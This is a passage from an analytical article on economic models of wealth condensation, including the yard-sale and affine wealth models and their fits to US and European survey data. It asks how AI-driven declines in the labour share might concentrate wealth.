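If people save the same fraction of wages and capital income, substituting s/g into the definition of ℓ makes ℓ equal to the growth rate times the labour share. The worked economy fits this rule with 2% growth. An AI boom with 10% growth and a labour share of 10% would have an ℓ of 1%, almost as high as before, because new savings would be large compared with old wealth. However, the ratio of wealth to income would first have to fall from 5 to 1, and investors anticipating the boom would raise it by bidding up stock prices.

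The rule underestimates the risk of condensation if owners save a larger share of their income than workers do. Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, assumes that they do, and identifies wage earners' purchases of shares as the inflow that prevents runaway condensation. In general, ℓ is the growth rate times the fraction of all saving that comes from wages. Suppose people save 5% of wages and 17.5% of capital income. At a labour share of 60%, total saving is then 10% of income, and 2% growth gives an ℓ of 0.6% and an exponent of 1.47. If the labour share is 10% instead, ℓ is 0.06% and the exponent is 1.05, which is below the level at which wealth begins to condense among 130 million households.

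People may also spend a smaller fraction of their wealth as they get richer, a case Astuti analysed. Below a certain level of wealth, people eventually spend their windfalls, and inequality looks stable for a very long time. Sooner or later a lucky owner passes that level, and from then on their fortune tends to grow without limit.

Falling wages could also reduce total wealth, which would soften the drop in ℓ. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) models households that decide how much to save based on their wages, their risk of losing skills and their share of the profits from automation. In the model, automation lowers the capital stock if many jobs are exposed, old equipment becomes obsolete quickly and few people own the gains, but raises it if productivity rises more and ownership is broader. A rough comparison with American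 data puts the United States near the boundary between these outcomes. All households in the model earn the same return, so it can't test the exponent itself.

### The capital share and the exponent

Moll and colleagues derived a direct link between the capital share and the exponent without assuming that yearly returns are random. In their basic model, a household's total wealth, including the value of its future wages, grows at a steady rate a. From time to time, a shock wipes out the household's savings and leaves it with only its wages. The shock can stand for a death without an heir, a failed business or a spendthrift generation. The richest households are those that have gone longest without a shock.

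If such shocks arrive at a yearly rate p, the exponent is p/a. Let K be total capital and H the total value of future wages. For capital to stay constant, the growth a(K + H) must replace the loss pK, so a/p equals K/(K + H). That fraction is the net capital share, capital's part of income after depreciation. The exponent is therefore 1 divided by the net capital share.

| Labour share of net income | Exponent in Moll and colleagues' basic model | Exponent in the worked economy |
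|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.50 | 1.94 |
| 40% | 1.67 | 1.63 |
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.31 |
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.16 |
| 0% | 1 | 1 |

The two models happen to be close in the middle rows because of the numbers chosen for the worked economy. They agree at zero because, in both models, people with little wealth need wages to build it up. As wages become unimportant, a few old fortunes have to supply nearly all the capital.

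The basic model fits present data poorly. With a net capital share of about 20%, it gives an exponent of 5, while the actual value for top incomes is about 1.4. An extended version adds random returns and lets only 6.6% of households invest in business capital. These investors borrow to hold business capital worth more than twice their own wealth, so their wealth has a volatility of about 17% a year, close to the 16% used above. With a net capital share of 15%, this version gives an exponent of 1.5.

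That result comes from an approximation for small capital shares. A linear extrapolation gives an exponent of 1 at a capital share of only 23%. The approximation must fail before that point, because total wealth would be infinite at an exponent of 1, and the economy has a steady state with finite wealth as long as wages are positive.

Moll and colleagues also use the extended model to estimate that the automation of routine jobs since 1980 lowered the exponent for American incomes from 1.85 to 1.54, about three quarters of the observed change. Most of this effect arises because automation raises returns, so successful investors build up their fortunes faster. Little of it comes from the rich owning more capital than other people. That difference in ownership means a rise of one percentage point in the capital share adds only 0.07 points to the income share of the top 1%.

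### Unequal wages, divided estates and the real starting point

In the worked example, everyone earns the same wage. If wages differ for reasons unrelated to wealth, the exponent stays the same, because the growth of the average pulls down the largest fortunes. Households that save nothing end up much poorer than the model predicts.

Very high pay could produce a power law of its own, but wages are too equal for that to dominate. *Capital and Labor Income Pareto Exponents across Time and Space* (2020) reports a typical exponent of about 3 for labour income, and finds that the exponent for capital income is lower and only weakly related to it. In a model in the same paper, a wage exponent of 3 corresponds to a wealth exponent of 1.20. The equalising effect of wages weakens if the wealthiest people earn the highest wages. In the extreme case where saved wages are proportional to wealth, they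 are equivalent to an additional return on it. A labour share that consisted mostly of executives' pay would therefore equalise wealth less than the table suggests.

Inheritance could matter more. The formula treats each family line as one owner who never dies. If instead every couple divides its estate equally between two children, who choose partners without regard to wealth, each generation halves the largest fortunes and combines the halves with more ordinary ones. The exponent without wages or taxes becomes 2 ln 2/(σ²T), where T is the length of a generation. With T at 30 years and a volatility σ of 16%, this is 1.8, so wealth wouldn't condense even at a labour share of zero.

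Dividing estates would make no difference if the children of the rich always married people as rich as themselves. Real marriages only partly follow this pattern. The protection from dividing estates also disappears when volatility exceeds about 21%.

Real wealth is already more unequal at the top than in the worked example, with an exponent of about 1.5 instead of 1.94. If saved wages of 1.2% a year were the only equalising force, an exponent of 1.5 would imply a volatility of 22%. The exponent would then fall to 1.25 at a labour share of 30% and to 1.08 at 10%, and wealth would begin to condense in a population of 130 million households at a labour share of 6.4%. Keeping the exponent at 1.5 without wages would require a levy of 1.2% a year, nearly twice the earlier figure, and people would again have to save the whole payout. If taxes and the division of estates already reduce inequality,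 wages contribute less to the present exponent, and losing them would lower it by less.

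## The yard-sale model: condensation from fair exchanges

In the yard-sale model, luck comes from trade rather than from investment returns, as it does in Bouchaud and Mézard's model. In each trade, a fair coin toss decides which person wins a small amount from the other. Without redistribution, one person ends up with everything. An extended version adds a wealth tax and an advantage for the richer person in each trade, and wealth condenses when the advantage is larger than the tax.

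### The exchange rule

The physicist Anirban Chakraborti proposed the yard-sale model in 2002, and the science writer Brian Hayes named it. In the model, two randomly chosen people bet a fixed fraction of the poorer one's wealth on a coin toss. Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Oligarchy as a Phase Transition*, interpret the stake as a pricing mistake. If people swap goods of equal value, nobody's wealth changes, but if the buyer overpays, some wealth passes to the seller.

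Suppose one person has 100 coins, another has 1,000, and they repeatedly bet 20% of the poorer one's wealth. If the poorer person wins and then loses, they go from 100 to 120 to 96, and if they lose and then win, they go from 100 to 80 to 96. Either way, the richer person gains 4 coins. After 50 wins and 50 losses, the poorer person has about 13 coins, provided they remain the poorer of the two throughout.

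The bets are still fair on average. After two tosses the poorer person has 144, 96, 96 or 64 coins, with equal probability, for an average of 100. But three of the four outcomes are below 100, and the average reaches 100 only because winning both tosses leaves them with 144. To avoid losing wealth in the long run, the poorer person would have to win 55% of the tosses.

Wealth can condense even when the coin slightly favours the poorer party. Wagner gives a general formula for the break-even point. With stakes of 50%, the poorer party would have to win 63% of the time to break even. With very small stakes, the figure approaches one half.

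Whether wealth condenses depends on whose wealth sets the stake. In an older model, which Hayes called the theft-and-fraud model, the loser pays a fraction of their own wealth, so the richer person in the example would risk 200 coins against the other's 20. Wealth then settles into a stable distribution without condensing. *An H theorem for Boltzmann's equation for the Yard-Sale Model* (Boghosian, Johnson and Marcq, 2014) recounts Hayes's objection that nobody in such an economy would willingly trade with a poorer person.

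### Why one person ends up with everything

*A new probabilistic analysis of the yard-sale model* (Börgers and Greengard, 2023) gives a short proof that a single owner eventually holds all wealth. The proof uses the sum of everyone's squared wealth shares, which is Y₂ from the first section.

Suppose two people hold shares a and b of all wealth and stake an amount s, also measured as a share of the total. After the coin toss, their squared shares add up to a² + b² + 2s² on average, so each exchange raises Y₂ by an average of 2s². If each person owns half of all wealth and stakes 20% of that half, s is 0.1 and Y₂ rises from 0.50 to 0.52 whoever wins.

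The proof shows that the stakes shrink to zero, because Y₂ can never exceed 1. A stake is a fraction of the poorer party's wealth, and any two people can meet, so at least one person in every pair must end up with nothing, which leaves only one person with any wealth.

Each person's chance of becoming this owner equals their share of wealth at the start, because fair tosses never change anyone's expected share. Someone who starts with 1% of all wealth has a 1% chance of getting the rest. Staking a smaller fraction of their wealth when they are the poorer party does not change these odds.

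Boghosian and colleagues had earlier proved a similar result for a population large enough to treat as continuous, where the Gini coefficient never falls and approaches 1. Cohen and Boghosian (2023), in *Bounding the Approach to Oligarchy in a Variant of the Yard-Sale Model*, cite several further proofs and conclude from related work that condensation is more likely the rule than the exception when exchanges between pairs are unbiased. They also derive a limit on how fast the Gini coefficient can rise in a variant with smaller stakes among the rich. This limit rises as more people have almost no wealth.

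The basic model does not resemble a real economy even before it reaches this end state. Wagner simulated 500,000 people and found a Pareto exponent close to 0, far below the value of about 1.5 for real fortunes.

The proof also requires that anyone can trade with anyone else. *Extended Yard Sale model of wealth distribution on Erdős-Rényi random networks* (2025) cites a result by Börgers and Greengard for people who trade only with fixed partners. Wealth then condenses locally, so that no two wealthy people are partners, and many separate owners can remain. In Bouchaud and Mézard's model, by contrast, having few trading partners makes condensation easier.

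### Adding a flat wealth tax

Suppose a tax takes a fraction χ of everyone's wealth after each exchange and returns the revenue in equal shares. In a population of N, everyone then always has at least χ/N of all wealth, so, as Börgers and Greengard point out, nobody can own everything. In a large country this minimum is tiny, and by itself it would still allow one person to own half of all wealth. But if the coin is fair, the richest people gain nothing on average from exchanges and lose a fraction χ of their wealth to the tax each time, so in a very large population none of them can keep more than a negligible share.

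When stakes are small, the wealth distribution depends only on the ratio of redistribution to the variance that exchanges cause. Boghosian and colleagues call this ratio "redistribution per transaction" and write it as τ. From here on, χ denotes this ratio.

This χ corresponds to φ/σ² in Bouchaud and Mézard's model. A very poor person is almost always the poorer party, so each exchange puts the same fraction of their wealth at risk, much like a random return. The two models give the same formula for the distribution of wealth among the very poor. If exchanges give a poor person's wealth a volatility of 16% a year, a χ of 0.25 means a redistribution rate of 0.64% a year.

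The models differ in how they distribute the largest fortunes. A billionaire's partners can stake only a fraction of their own wealth, so exchanges hardly change a billion-dollar fortune in percentage terms. The number of very large fortunes therefore falls off like the tail of a bell curve, much faster than a power law. When χ is low, wealth approximately follows a power law over a wide range below that tail. The exponent approaches 0.5 at the lowest tax rates, which would mean condensation if the power law continued indefinitely.

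The next table compares the two models, using a formula that Boghosian and colleagues fitted to their numerical solutions.

| χ, or φ/σ² | Redistribution rate at 16% volatility, per year | Gini coefficient, Bouchaud–Mézard | Gini coefficient, yard-sale with a fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.56% | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 1.28% | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 0.25 | 0.64% | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 0.05 | 0.13% | 0.88 | 0.71 |

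Exchanges can themselves redistribute wealth, without a tax. In *Kinetic Models of Wealth Distribution Having Extreme Inequality*, Ghosh, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) replaced some of the yard-sale exchanges with ones in which two people pool all their money and divide it at random. On average, this moves half the difference between them from the richer to the poorer. In simulations of 100 to 800 people, the share of wealth held by the ten richest fell as the population grew, and it appeared to approach zero for every positive fraction of pooled exchanges they tried.

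The same paper describes a model in which a small group owns almost everything, but the members of this group keep changing. People trade only with those next to them in the wealth ranking, and the ten richest hold 99.98% of all wealth regardless of the population's size. On average, a person stays among these ten for about 66 rounds of trading.

### An advantage for the richer party

In the extended yard-sale model, the coin is biased towards the richer party in proportion to the difference in wealth between the two people. The wealth-attained advantage ζ sets the strength of this bias.

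To see when this leads to condensation, suppose one person, the oligarch, holds a share c of all wealth in a very large population. The stake in each exchange is proportional to the partner's wealth, and the bias is nearly proportional to the oligarch's own. Average winnings are proportional to the product of the two. Since everyone else together holds 1 − c, the oligarch's share grows by ζc(1 − c) per unit of time. The tax takes χc, and one person's equal payment is negligible. This gives

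change in c per unit of time = c [ζ(1 − c) − χ]

Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and Wang derived this equation in *The Growth of Oligarchy in a Yard-Sale Model of Asset Exchange* (2016). If χ is larger than ζ, the bracket is always negative, so the oligarch's share shrinks towards zero. If ζ is larger, a small share grows at a rate of ζ − χ. Growth slows as other people have less to lose, and the share settles at 1 − χ/ζ. This S-shaped path is called logistic growth.

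Both parameters can be turned into yearly rates by multiplying them by the yearly variance. The tax then becomes the redistribution rate φ, and the advantage becomes the extra average return that a very large fortune earns from exchange. Volatility cancels out of the comparison, so the threshold is simply the point at which redistribution equals the extra return. With redistribution of 1% a year, the equation gives:

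| Extra return on the largest fortunes, per year | Oligarch's eventual share | Time to grow from 1% of all wealth to half the eventual share |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or less | 0 | – |
| 1.5% | 33% | 700 years |
| 2% | 50% | 390 years |
| 3% | 67% | 210 years |
| 5% | 80% | 110 years |

The wealthiest can therefore be well past the threshold for generations before anyone holds a large share of total wealth. Bouchaud and Mézard's result that any positive redistribution rate prevents condensation does not hold here, because the largest fortunes earn higher returns on average.

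In simulations with 64 to 512 people, Boghosian and colleagues found that the richest person's share approached 1 − χ/ζ as the population grew. Everyone else's wealth has a thin-tailed distribution both above and below the threshold.

Boghosian and colleagues suggest that a Gini coefficient above 0.6 probably indicates condensed wealth unless redistribution is very low. Most countries have wealth Gini coefficients between 0.6 and 0.8, while most of the surviving hunter-gatherer societies that researchers have studied are at 0.25 or below. But the inference is weak without an estimate of χ. With a fair coin and no oligarch, the model gives a Gini coefficient of 0.62 at a χ of 0.1. At a volatility of 40%, that χ corresponds to a redistribution rate of 1.6% a year, which is not negligible. Fitting the whole Lorenz curve, as later work has done with US survey data, is a better test.

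### Which taxes prevent condensation

A tax on gains from exchange is less effective against condensation than a tax on wealth. Wagner considers an income tax that takes a fraction of each gain and refunds the same fraction of each loss. Gains and losses cancel across the population, so the tax raises no net revenue and only shrinks the stakes. A 50% tax reduces a 20% stake to 10%. One win and one loss then leave the poorer party with 99% of their wealth instead of 96%, so condensation still happens but takes about four times as long. A wealth tax keeps taking money from the richest person even when trade has almost stopped.

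Wagner reports that condensation also occurs if only the winners pay the tax and everyone gets an equal share of the revenue. With two people, this is easy to confirm because the tax again just reduces the stake. With more people, the two taxes are no longer equivalent, and Wagner relies on earlier work for the claim that condensation still occurs.

An income tax helps if there is also a wealth tax. The income tax shrinks the stakes of each exchange, which reduces variance and raises χ. It also reduces the richer party's expected winnings, so a 50% income tax with full refunds for losses halves the redistribution rate needed to prevent condensation.

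When a wealth tax's rate varies with wealth, only the rate on the very largest fortunes affects the threshold for oligarchy, according to Boghosian and colleagues. A tax that is steep for millionaires but fades out for billionaires would reduce inequality among most people without preventing an oligarchy.

The order of events can also affect the outcome. In the extended yard-sale model, the oligarch's eventual share of wealth rises gradually from zero as ζ passes χ, and it returns to zero if χ rises again. In an older version by Moukarzel and colleagues, the richer party had a fixed advantage, however small the difference in wealth, and the economy jumped straight to one person owning everything.

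Giordano, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Economic Inequality*, found an abrupt change in a model without pairwise trade. At each step the state taxes everyone and replaces the poorest person with a newcomer whose wealth is a random amount between zero and twice the tax revenue. In simulations of 1,000 people, when the tax took a smaller percentage from the rich than from the poor, one or a few people could escape replacement permanently and hold a large share of all wealth.

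Giordano and colleagues then raised the tax slowly and lowered it again. They measured its strength by the most a newcomer could receive, as a multiple of average wealth. When everyone paid the same amount, both an unequal and a more equal state were stable at strengths between about 1.5 and 2.8. The outcome in that range depended on where the economy had started, so breaking up an established elite took a stronger tax than preventing one from forming. With proportional or progressive taxes, the jump between states and the dependence on history disappeared.

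These multiples are hard to translate into real tax rates because the model's steps do not correspond to years. In the time the model takes to make as many replacements as there are people in the population, a tax of strength 1.5 collects 75% of all wealth and a tax of strength 2.8 collects 140%. If that time were a 30-year generation, the tax would take roughly 2.5% to 4.7% of wealth a year. The model also discards the wealth of each person it removes, so its thresholds do not carry over to the yard-sale model.

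### What AI could change

The yard-sale model has no wages, but they can be added. Saved wages act like redistribution, as they do in Bouchaud and Mézard's model, so wealth condenses when the extra return exceeds φ + ℓ, where ℓ is saved wages as a fraction of all wealth. AI could move an economy towards this threshold by lowering wages and by raising the returns of people who are already rich.

Suppose that in the worked economy of the previous section, the largest fortunes earn an extra 1% a year and there is no other redistribution:

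| Labour share | Saved wages ℓ, per year | Oligarch's eventual share |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.2% | 0 |
| 40% | 0.8% | 20% |
| 20% | 0.4% | 60% |
| 10% | 0.2% | 80% |
| 0% | 0 | 100% |

With the advantage, condensation begins when the labour share falls to 50%, compared with about 3.4% without it in a country of 130 million households. If there were no wages, preventing condensation would require an annual levy of more than 1% of wealth, with the proceeds divided equally and saved by the recipients. Condensation would be slow, however. At a labour share of 20%, an oligarch who started with 1% of all wealth would need about 680 years to reach 30%.

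The advantage may also change. Wagner mentions that richer people can hire legal and financial professionals and borrow on better terms. AI could increase this advantage if the most profitable AI companies stayed private and sold shares only to large investors, or if the best trading systems were expensive. It could also reduce the advantage by giving ordinary savers cheap financial advice. In the worked example, raising the extra return from 1% to 2% would eventually give an oligarch 40% of all wealth, even if the labour share stayed at 60%. A later section covers the evidence on how much more the rich actually earn.

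### Objections to exchange models

Many economists doubt that models of this kind describe an economy at all. Mauro Gallegati and co-authors published a well-known critique in 2006, and *Kinetic models of immediate exchange* (Heinsalu and Patriarca, 2015) answers the main objections to kinetic exchange models.

One objection is that trade in these models looks like gambling. Real buyers and sellers use what they know to decide whether a deal is worthwhile, while people in the model accept the result of a coin flip. Heinsalu and Patriarca reply that the models are statistical and are not meant to describe individual trades. They concede that the models lack a satisfactory account of the underlying behaviour, and that their main justification is that they produce realistic distributions of wealth. Interpreting the stake as a pricing error makes the yard-sale rule more plausible, since people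 can misprice goods without meaning to gamble.

Different rules can produce a realistic wealth distribution, so producing one is only weak support for a model. Heinsalu and Patriarca propose a rule in which each party hands over a random fraction of what they own and receives a random fraction of what the other owns. Most people then end up near the average, and nobody owns everything. When they also let either party refuse a trade, they found the same type of distribution for a wide range of refusal criteria, as long as these treated both sides alike. Their rule shares a weakness with the theft-and-fraud model, which is that a rich person loses on average by trading with a poor one. The disagreement over condensation is therefore about how much richer people put at risk when they trade.

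Data on this are scarce because researchers need to know both the size of each transaction and the wealth of both people. Wagner used millions of transactions in the cryptocurrency Ethereum, whose public records show the balances on both sides. The pattern of transfers implied a highly unequal long-run distribution, but Wagner notes that it is uncertain how closely cryptocurrency transactions resemble ordinary ones.

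The most important objection for AI is that these models hold total wealth fixed. Real economies produce and consume, so one person's gain need not be another's loss. Heinsalu and Patriarca show that if production and consumption make everyone's wealth grow or shrink at the same percentage rate, dividing out this common growth recovers the original model. The average return drops out of Bouchaud and Mézard's equation in the same way.

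Heinsalu and Patriarca acknowledge that the reply fails when production and consumption differ strongly between people. An economy in which a few owners of AI capital produce most of the growth would be such a case. Those owners could become richer than everyone else without taking wealth from them, and the term 1 − c, which slows an oligarch's growth in the yard-sale model, would no longer limit them in the same way. Boghosian and colleagues say that the model needs production, consumption and a more realistic treatment of redistribution before anyone uses it to study policy.

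## Fitting the affine wealth model to US households, 1989 to 2016

The extended yard-sale model predicts a whole Lorenz curve, so researchers can compare it with surveys of real households. Li, Boghosian and Li made this comparison for the United States in *The Affine Wealth Model* (2016), which they later revised to include the 2016 survey. In their best fit to every survey from 1989 to 2016, the country is past the threshold for condensation, and a vanishingly small group holds 22% to 32% of all wealth.

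If the fits are right, AI would deepen a wealth condensation that began long ago. But it is hard to tell from a Lorenz curve whether the wealth is held by a tiny oligarchy or a million rich households, and other data on the rich suggest the million households.

### Adding debt

In the yard-sale model nobody's wealth can fall below zero, but about 10.9% of Americans owed more than they owned in 2016. Li and colleagues therefore give both people in each exchange a loan of the same size. The two trade as in the extended yard-sale model, then pay the loans back. Someone who started with little and lost ends up with negative wealth.

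The loan is a fraction κ of average wealth, with the loan included in that average. In 2016 κ was 0.058, so the loan was 6.2% of average wealth before the loan is added. If households owned $1 million on average, nobody could be more than $62,000 in debt.

Wealth still condenses when the advantage ζ exceeds the redistribution χ, but the oligarchy's share becomes

(1 − χ/ζ) / (1 − κ)

The denominator appears because repaying a small loan uses a noticeable part of an ordinary person's wealth but almost none of a very large fortune. For 2016, with χ = 0.036 and ζ = 0.050, the share is 0.28/0.942, or 29.7%.

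### The fits

The data come from the Survey of Consumer Finances, which the Federal Reserve runs every three years. The survey leaves out the 400 richest Americans listed by Forbes, so Li and colleagues added them using the magazine's estimates. For each of the ten surveys, they searched for the values of χ, ζ and κ that minimize the area between the model's Lorenz curve and the empirical one.

| Survey | χ | ζ | κ | Gini coefficient in the data | Oligarchy's share |
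|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 0.088 | 0.112 | 0.092 | 0.79 | 23.6% |
| 1995 | 0.104 | 0.146 | 0.096 | 0.79 | 31.8% |
| 2001 | 0.074 | 0.100 | 0.080 | 0.81 | 28.3% |
| 2007 | 0.070 | 0.100 | 0.076 | 0.82 | 32.5% |
| 2010 | 0.046 | 0.058 | 0.076 | 0.85 | 22.4% |
| 2013 | 0.048 | 0.066 | 0.078 | 0.85 | 29.6% |
| 2016 | 0.036 | 0.050 | 0.058 | 0.86 | 29.7% |

The two curves are almost indistinguishable on a graph. Li and colleagues measure the local error as the shortest distance from each data point to the model's curve, and it averages about 0.15% of the graph's width. In Scientific American's *Is Inequality Inevitable?* (2019), Boghosian wrote that his group knew of no other model that describes wealth data so accurately.

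For the 2013 data, Li and colleagues also fitted three simpler models. One is equivalent to Bouchaud and Mézard's model with everyone trading with everyone else. Its error averages about 2%, and it gives too much wealth to both the poor and the very rich. The fit's Gini coefficient of 0.83 corresponds to a Pareto exponent of about 1.16, at which the richest 1% would hold 58% of all wealth. (The χ printed for this fit, 0.0066, would give a Gini coefficient of 0.98, so it is probably a misprint.) The yard-sale model with a fair coin fits clearly better with the same number of parameters. Adding the advantage improves the fit at the top, and adding debt improves it at the bottom.

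### What the fit implies about AI

The fitted χ covers everything that pulls households towards the average, including saved wages, so it would fall if AI capital took over the income that workers now earn. Starting from the 2016 values and holding ζ and κ constant, the formula gives:

| Change in χ | χ | Oligarchy's eventual share |
|---|---|---|
| +39% | 0.050 | 0 |
| None | 0.036 | 30% |
| −25% | 0.027 | 49% |
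| −50% | 0.018 | 68% |
| −75% | 0.009 | 87% |

Each tenth of χ lost adds almost 8 percentage points to the oligarchy's share of wealth. The fit yields only the total χ, so the contribution of wages is unknown. If wages contributed half, a fall in the labour share from 60% to 20% would reduce χ by a third and raise the oligarchy's share to 55%. AI could also raise ζ, and doubling ζ has the same effect on the oligarchy's share as halving χ.

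χ would have to rise by 39% for the economy to leave the condensed state. We cannot tell from this percentage alone whether the reform would be modest, because its size in yearly terms depends on a quantity that the fit does not contain.

### Why χ is not a yearly tax rate

A χ of 0.036 looks like a wealth tax of 3.6% a year. However, χ is the yearly redistribution rate divided by the yearly variance that exchanges cause in a poor person's wealth. A Lorenz curve shows how wealth is spread at one moment and contains no information about how fast it changes hands. To convert χ into a yearly rate, one has to assume a volatility:

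| Assumed volatility of exchange | Redistribution in 2016, per year | Redistribution at the threshold, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 0.09% | 0.13% |
| 40% | 0.58% | 0.80% |
| 100% | 3.6% | 5.0% |

Reading χ as a yearly tax therefore assumes that exchanges typically double a poor household's wealth or wipe it out within a year. The last column also gives the total redistribution needed to prevent condensation if wages contributed nothing. It ranges from about an eighth of a percent to 5%, so the fit alone cannot determine how large a levy an automated economy would need.

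Trends in χ are equally hard to interpret. Both χ and ζ fell by more than half between 1989 and 2016. A 50% increase in the volatility of exchange would produce the same result with almost no change in the yearly rates, so the falls don't necessarily mean that the rich lost most of their advantage even as inequality rose.

Even if the volatility were known, the result would be a rate of redistribution, not a tax rate. Boghosian distinguishes redistribution, which moves wealth between people, from taxes that fund government activities. A government could tax heavily and redistribute little, and χ includes subsidies and other transfers as well as taxes.

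### How firm is the 30%?

Without debt, the best fit to the 2013 data has χ = 0.022 and ζ = 0.024, which gives the oligarchy 8.3% of all wealth. Adding debt, which was meant to describe the poorest tenth of households, raises that share to about 30%. A likely reason is that the model without debt can make the bottom half poor enough only by weakening redistribution, which also makes the rest of the population more unequal. With debt included, χ doubles and the middle becomes more equal, so matching the concentration of wealth at the top requires a larger oligarchy.

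The 8.3% is also sensitive to small changes in χ. All the values that Li and colleagues print for their yard-sale fits, with and without debt, are multiples of 0.002, which suggests that they searched in steps of that size. One step up in χ would have removed the oligarchy from the debt-free fit. The 2016 result is less sensitive, since moving χ and ζ by half a step in either direction gives the oligarchy a share between 26% and 33%.

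Every fit also assumes a steady state. Li and colleagues compare each survey with the distribution the model would reach if its parameters stayed constant, and they acknowledge that this works only if the parameters change slowly. But their estimates changed quickly between 2007 and 2010, when χ fell by a third and ζ by 42%. Over the same period, the oligarchy's share dropped from 32% to 22% while the Gini coefficient rose.

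The model rules out such a fast drop. In the logistic equation of Boghosian and colleagues, an oligarch's share approaches its final value at a rate of about ζ − χ. For the 2010 values, this rate is 1.2% a year even at a volatility of 100%, so three years would close about 4% of the gap to the final value. Polk and Boghosian (2020), in *The Nonuniversality of Wealth Distribution Tails Near Wealth Condensation Criticality*, cite later work in which changes over time are only a small correction in a reasonably stable economy. But the economy was hardly stable in the years around the 2008 financial crisis, and real wealth distributions also adjust slowly.

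Change would also be slow in the AI scenario. If χ halved at a volatility of 40%, the oligarchy's share of all wealth would take about 250 years to rise from 30% to 50%.

### Who holds the 30%

The Forbes 400 own far too little to be the oligarchy. Forbes valued the fortunes on its 2016 list at $2.4 trillion, while American households owned about $90 trillion, so the 400 held less than 3% of household wealth. The richest of them, Bill Gates, had $81 billion, or 0.09%.

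The gap remains even if the oligarchy includes as many as 0.1% of households. The richest 0.1% would then have to hold at least 30% of all wealth, but their share in the Federal Reserve's accounts was about 15% even in 2026, when the share of the top 1% was at a record. At current levels of concentration, the richest 0.8% of households, about a million of them, together hold 30%.

This difference barely affects the fit, which minimises the area between two Lorenz curves. In a condensed economy, the model's curve reaches the right-hand edge of the graph at about 70% and then rises vertically to 100%. The real curve also rises steeply there, but over the last 0.8% of households. If wealth within that group follows a power law with an exponent of 1.5, giving all of it to one person changes the average height of the curve by only 0.06 percentage points, less than half of the average local error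 of 0.15%. The model can therefore fit the data very accurately whether this wealth belongs to one person or to a million households.

The distinction matters for the AI question because wealth spread over a million households by a power law with an exponent of 1.5 is not condensed in the strict sense, even if it is very unequal.

### The shape of the tail

The model needs an oligarchy because the wealth distribution of its ordinary population has a thin, bell-curve (Gaussian) tail, which leaves no very rich people. By Polk and Boghosian's formula for this tail, with the 2016 parameters, the number of households falls by a factor of more than a trillion trillion between 100 and 300 times average wealth. Under a power law with an exponent of 1.5, it falls by a factor of 5 over the same range.

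In 2016, 300 times average household wealth was a little over $200 million, while the poorest member of the Forbes 400 had $1.7 billion. Extending the power law down from the Forbes list suggests that roughly 9,000 households had more than $200 million. The model can only count these households as part of the oligarchy, so much of the oligarchy's 30% is wealth that a power law would assign to ordinary rich households.

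Li and colleagues defend the thin tail by arguing that the evidence for power laws is solid for income but much weaker for wealth, which only about twenty countries measure directly in household surveys. They add that at the low χ of the US fits, the model's middle range, where most data lie, is easy to mistake for a power law, and that counting a few oligarchs as part of the ordinary population makes its tail look longer than it is.

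Earlier tests of the power law gave mixed results. Wildauer and Heck (2023) review them in *Was Pareto right?* and find that many studies supporting the law rely on inspecting graphs, while several formal tests reject a strict power law. One of these formal tests, by Brzezinski, supported the law in only 7 of 24 years of American rich lists. But journalists compile such lists, often round the figures, and cover very few people. The Forbes 400 are about 0.0003% of American households.

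Wildauer and Heck instead used the Survey of Consumer Finances, corrected for the 400 families missing from it. Above the 91st percentile, where wealth spans three orders of magnitude, they found strong support for distributions that approach a power law as wealth increases. Exponential and lognormal distributions fitted consistently worse. A strict power law was second best, but above the 99th percentile it still fitted well, and the concentration of wealth within the tail stabilises there, as a power law requires.

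This evidence weighs against the thin tail, since a Gaussian tail falls even faster than an exponential one. It tests the affine wealth model only indirectly, because none of the distributions combines a thin tail with a separate oligarchy. But such an oligarchy would make wealth appear increasingly concentrated toward the top, and Wildauer and Heck found no such increase.

The model can produce a power law if the redistribution rate varies with wealth. Polk and Boghosian show that the rate on the largest fortunes must then approach ζ, and that the oligarchy's share is zero in that case. The model therefore cannot produce both a true Pareto tail and an oligarchy. If the tail of American wealth follows a power law, the country is at the threshold for oligarchy rather than well past it.

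Near the threshold, small differences in redistribution policy can change the shape of the tail. The rates that produce an exponential tail differ from those that produce a Pareto tail only by terms that shrink towards zero as wealth increases. Polk and Boghosian conclude that there is probably no universal law for the wealth of the rich. In a finite population, the rate at the top can differ slightly from ζ without changing the tail, because nobody is rich enough for the difference to matter.

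### European data and later surveys

Polk and Boghosian fitted the affine wealth model to 14 euro-area countries, using a survey from 2008–2010. The average local error ranged from 0.15% in Slovenia to 0.48% in France. In many countries, most of the error was in the tail. They suspect the Gaussian assumption causes this.

In 13 of the 14 countries χ was below ζ, the Netherlands being the exception. Polk and Boghosian call all of them "near-critical", meaning close to the threshold. Their parameters imply the following shares:

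| Country | χ | ζ | Gini coefficient of the fit | Oligarchy's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | 0.564 | 0.678 | 0.67 | 22% |
| Malta | 1.154 | 1.348 | 0.58 | 20% |
| Germany | 0.162 | 0.184 | 0.76 | 14% |
| France | 0.556 | 0.608 | 0.67 | 11% |
| Greece | 1.944 | 2.000 | 0.55 | 5% |
| Netherlands | 1.676 | 1.516 | 0.65 | 0 |

In the fits, Malta is more oligarchic than Germany, although its wealth is much more equally distributed. χ can't be read as a yearly tax rate, since Greece would then collect 194% of all wealth every year. Both Greek parameters, like Slovenia's, are close to 2, which may have been the upper limit of the search.

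No one seems to have fitted this model to US survey data from after 2016, although the Federal Reserve has since released the surveys for 2019 and 2022. People's Policy Project's *wealth distribution in 2022* (2023) reports that the richest tenth of households held 73% of wealth in the 2022 survey and the poorest half held 2%. Wealth therefore remained very unequally distributed, but these shares give only two points on the Lorenz curve, which are too few to determine the model's three parameters.

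### A rival fit from the physics of heat

Another model fits similar data without exchanges, taxes or an advantage for the rich. Frahm and Shepelyansky (2025), in *Wealth Thermalization Hypothesis*, treat wealth as energy. They imagine a ladder of wealth levels on which households move up and down through complicated interactions that conserve total wealth and the number of households. In many physical systems of this kind, chaotic motion leads to an equilibrium called the Rayleigh–Jeans distribution, in which the share of households on a rung with wealth E is proportional to

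1/(E + c)

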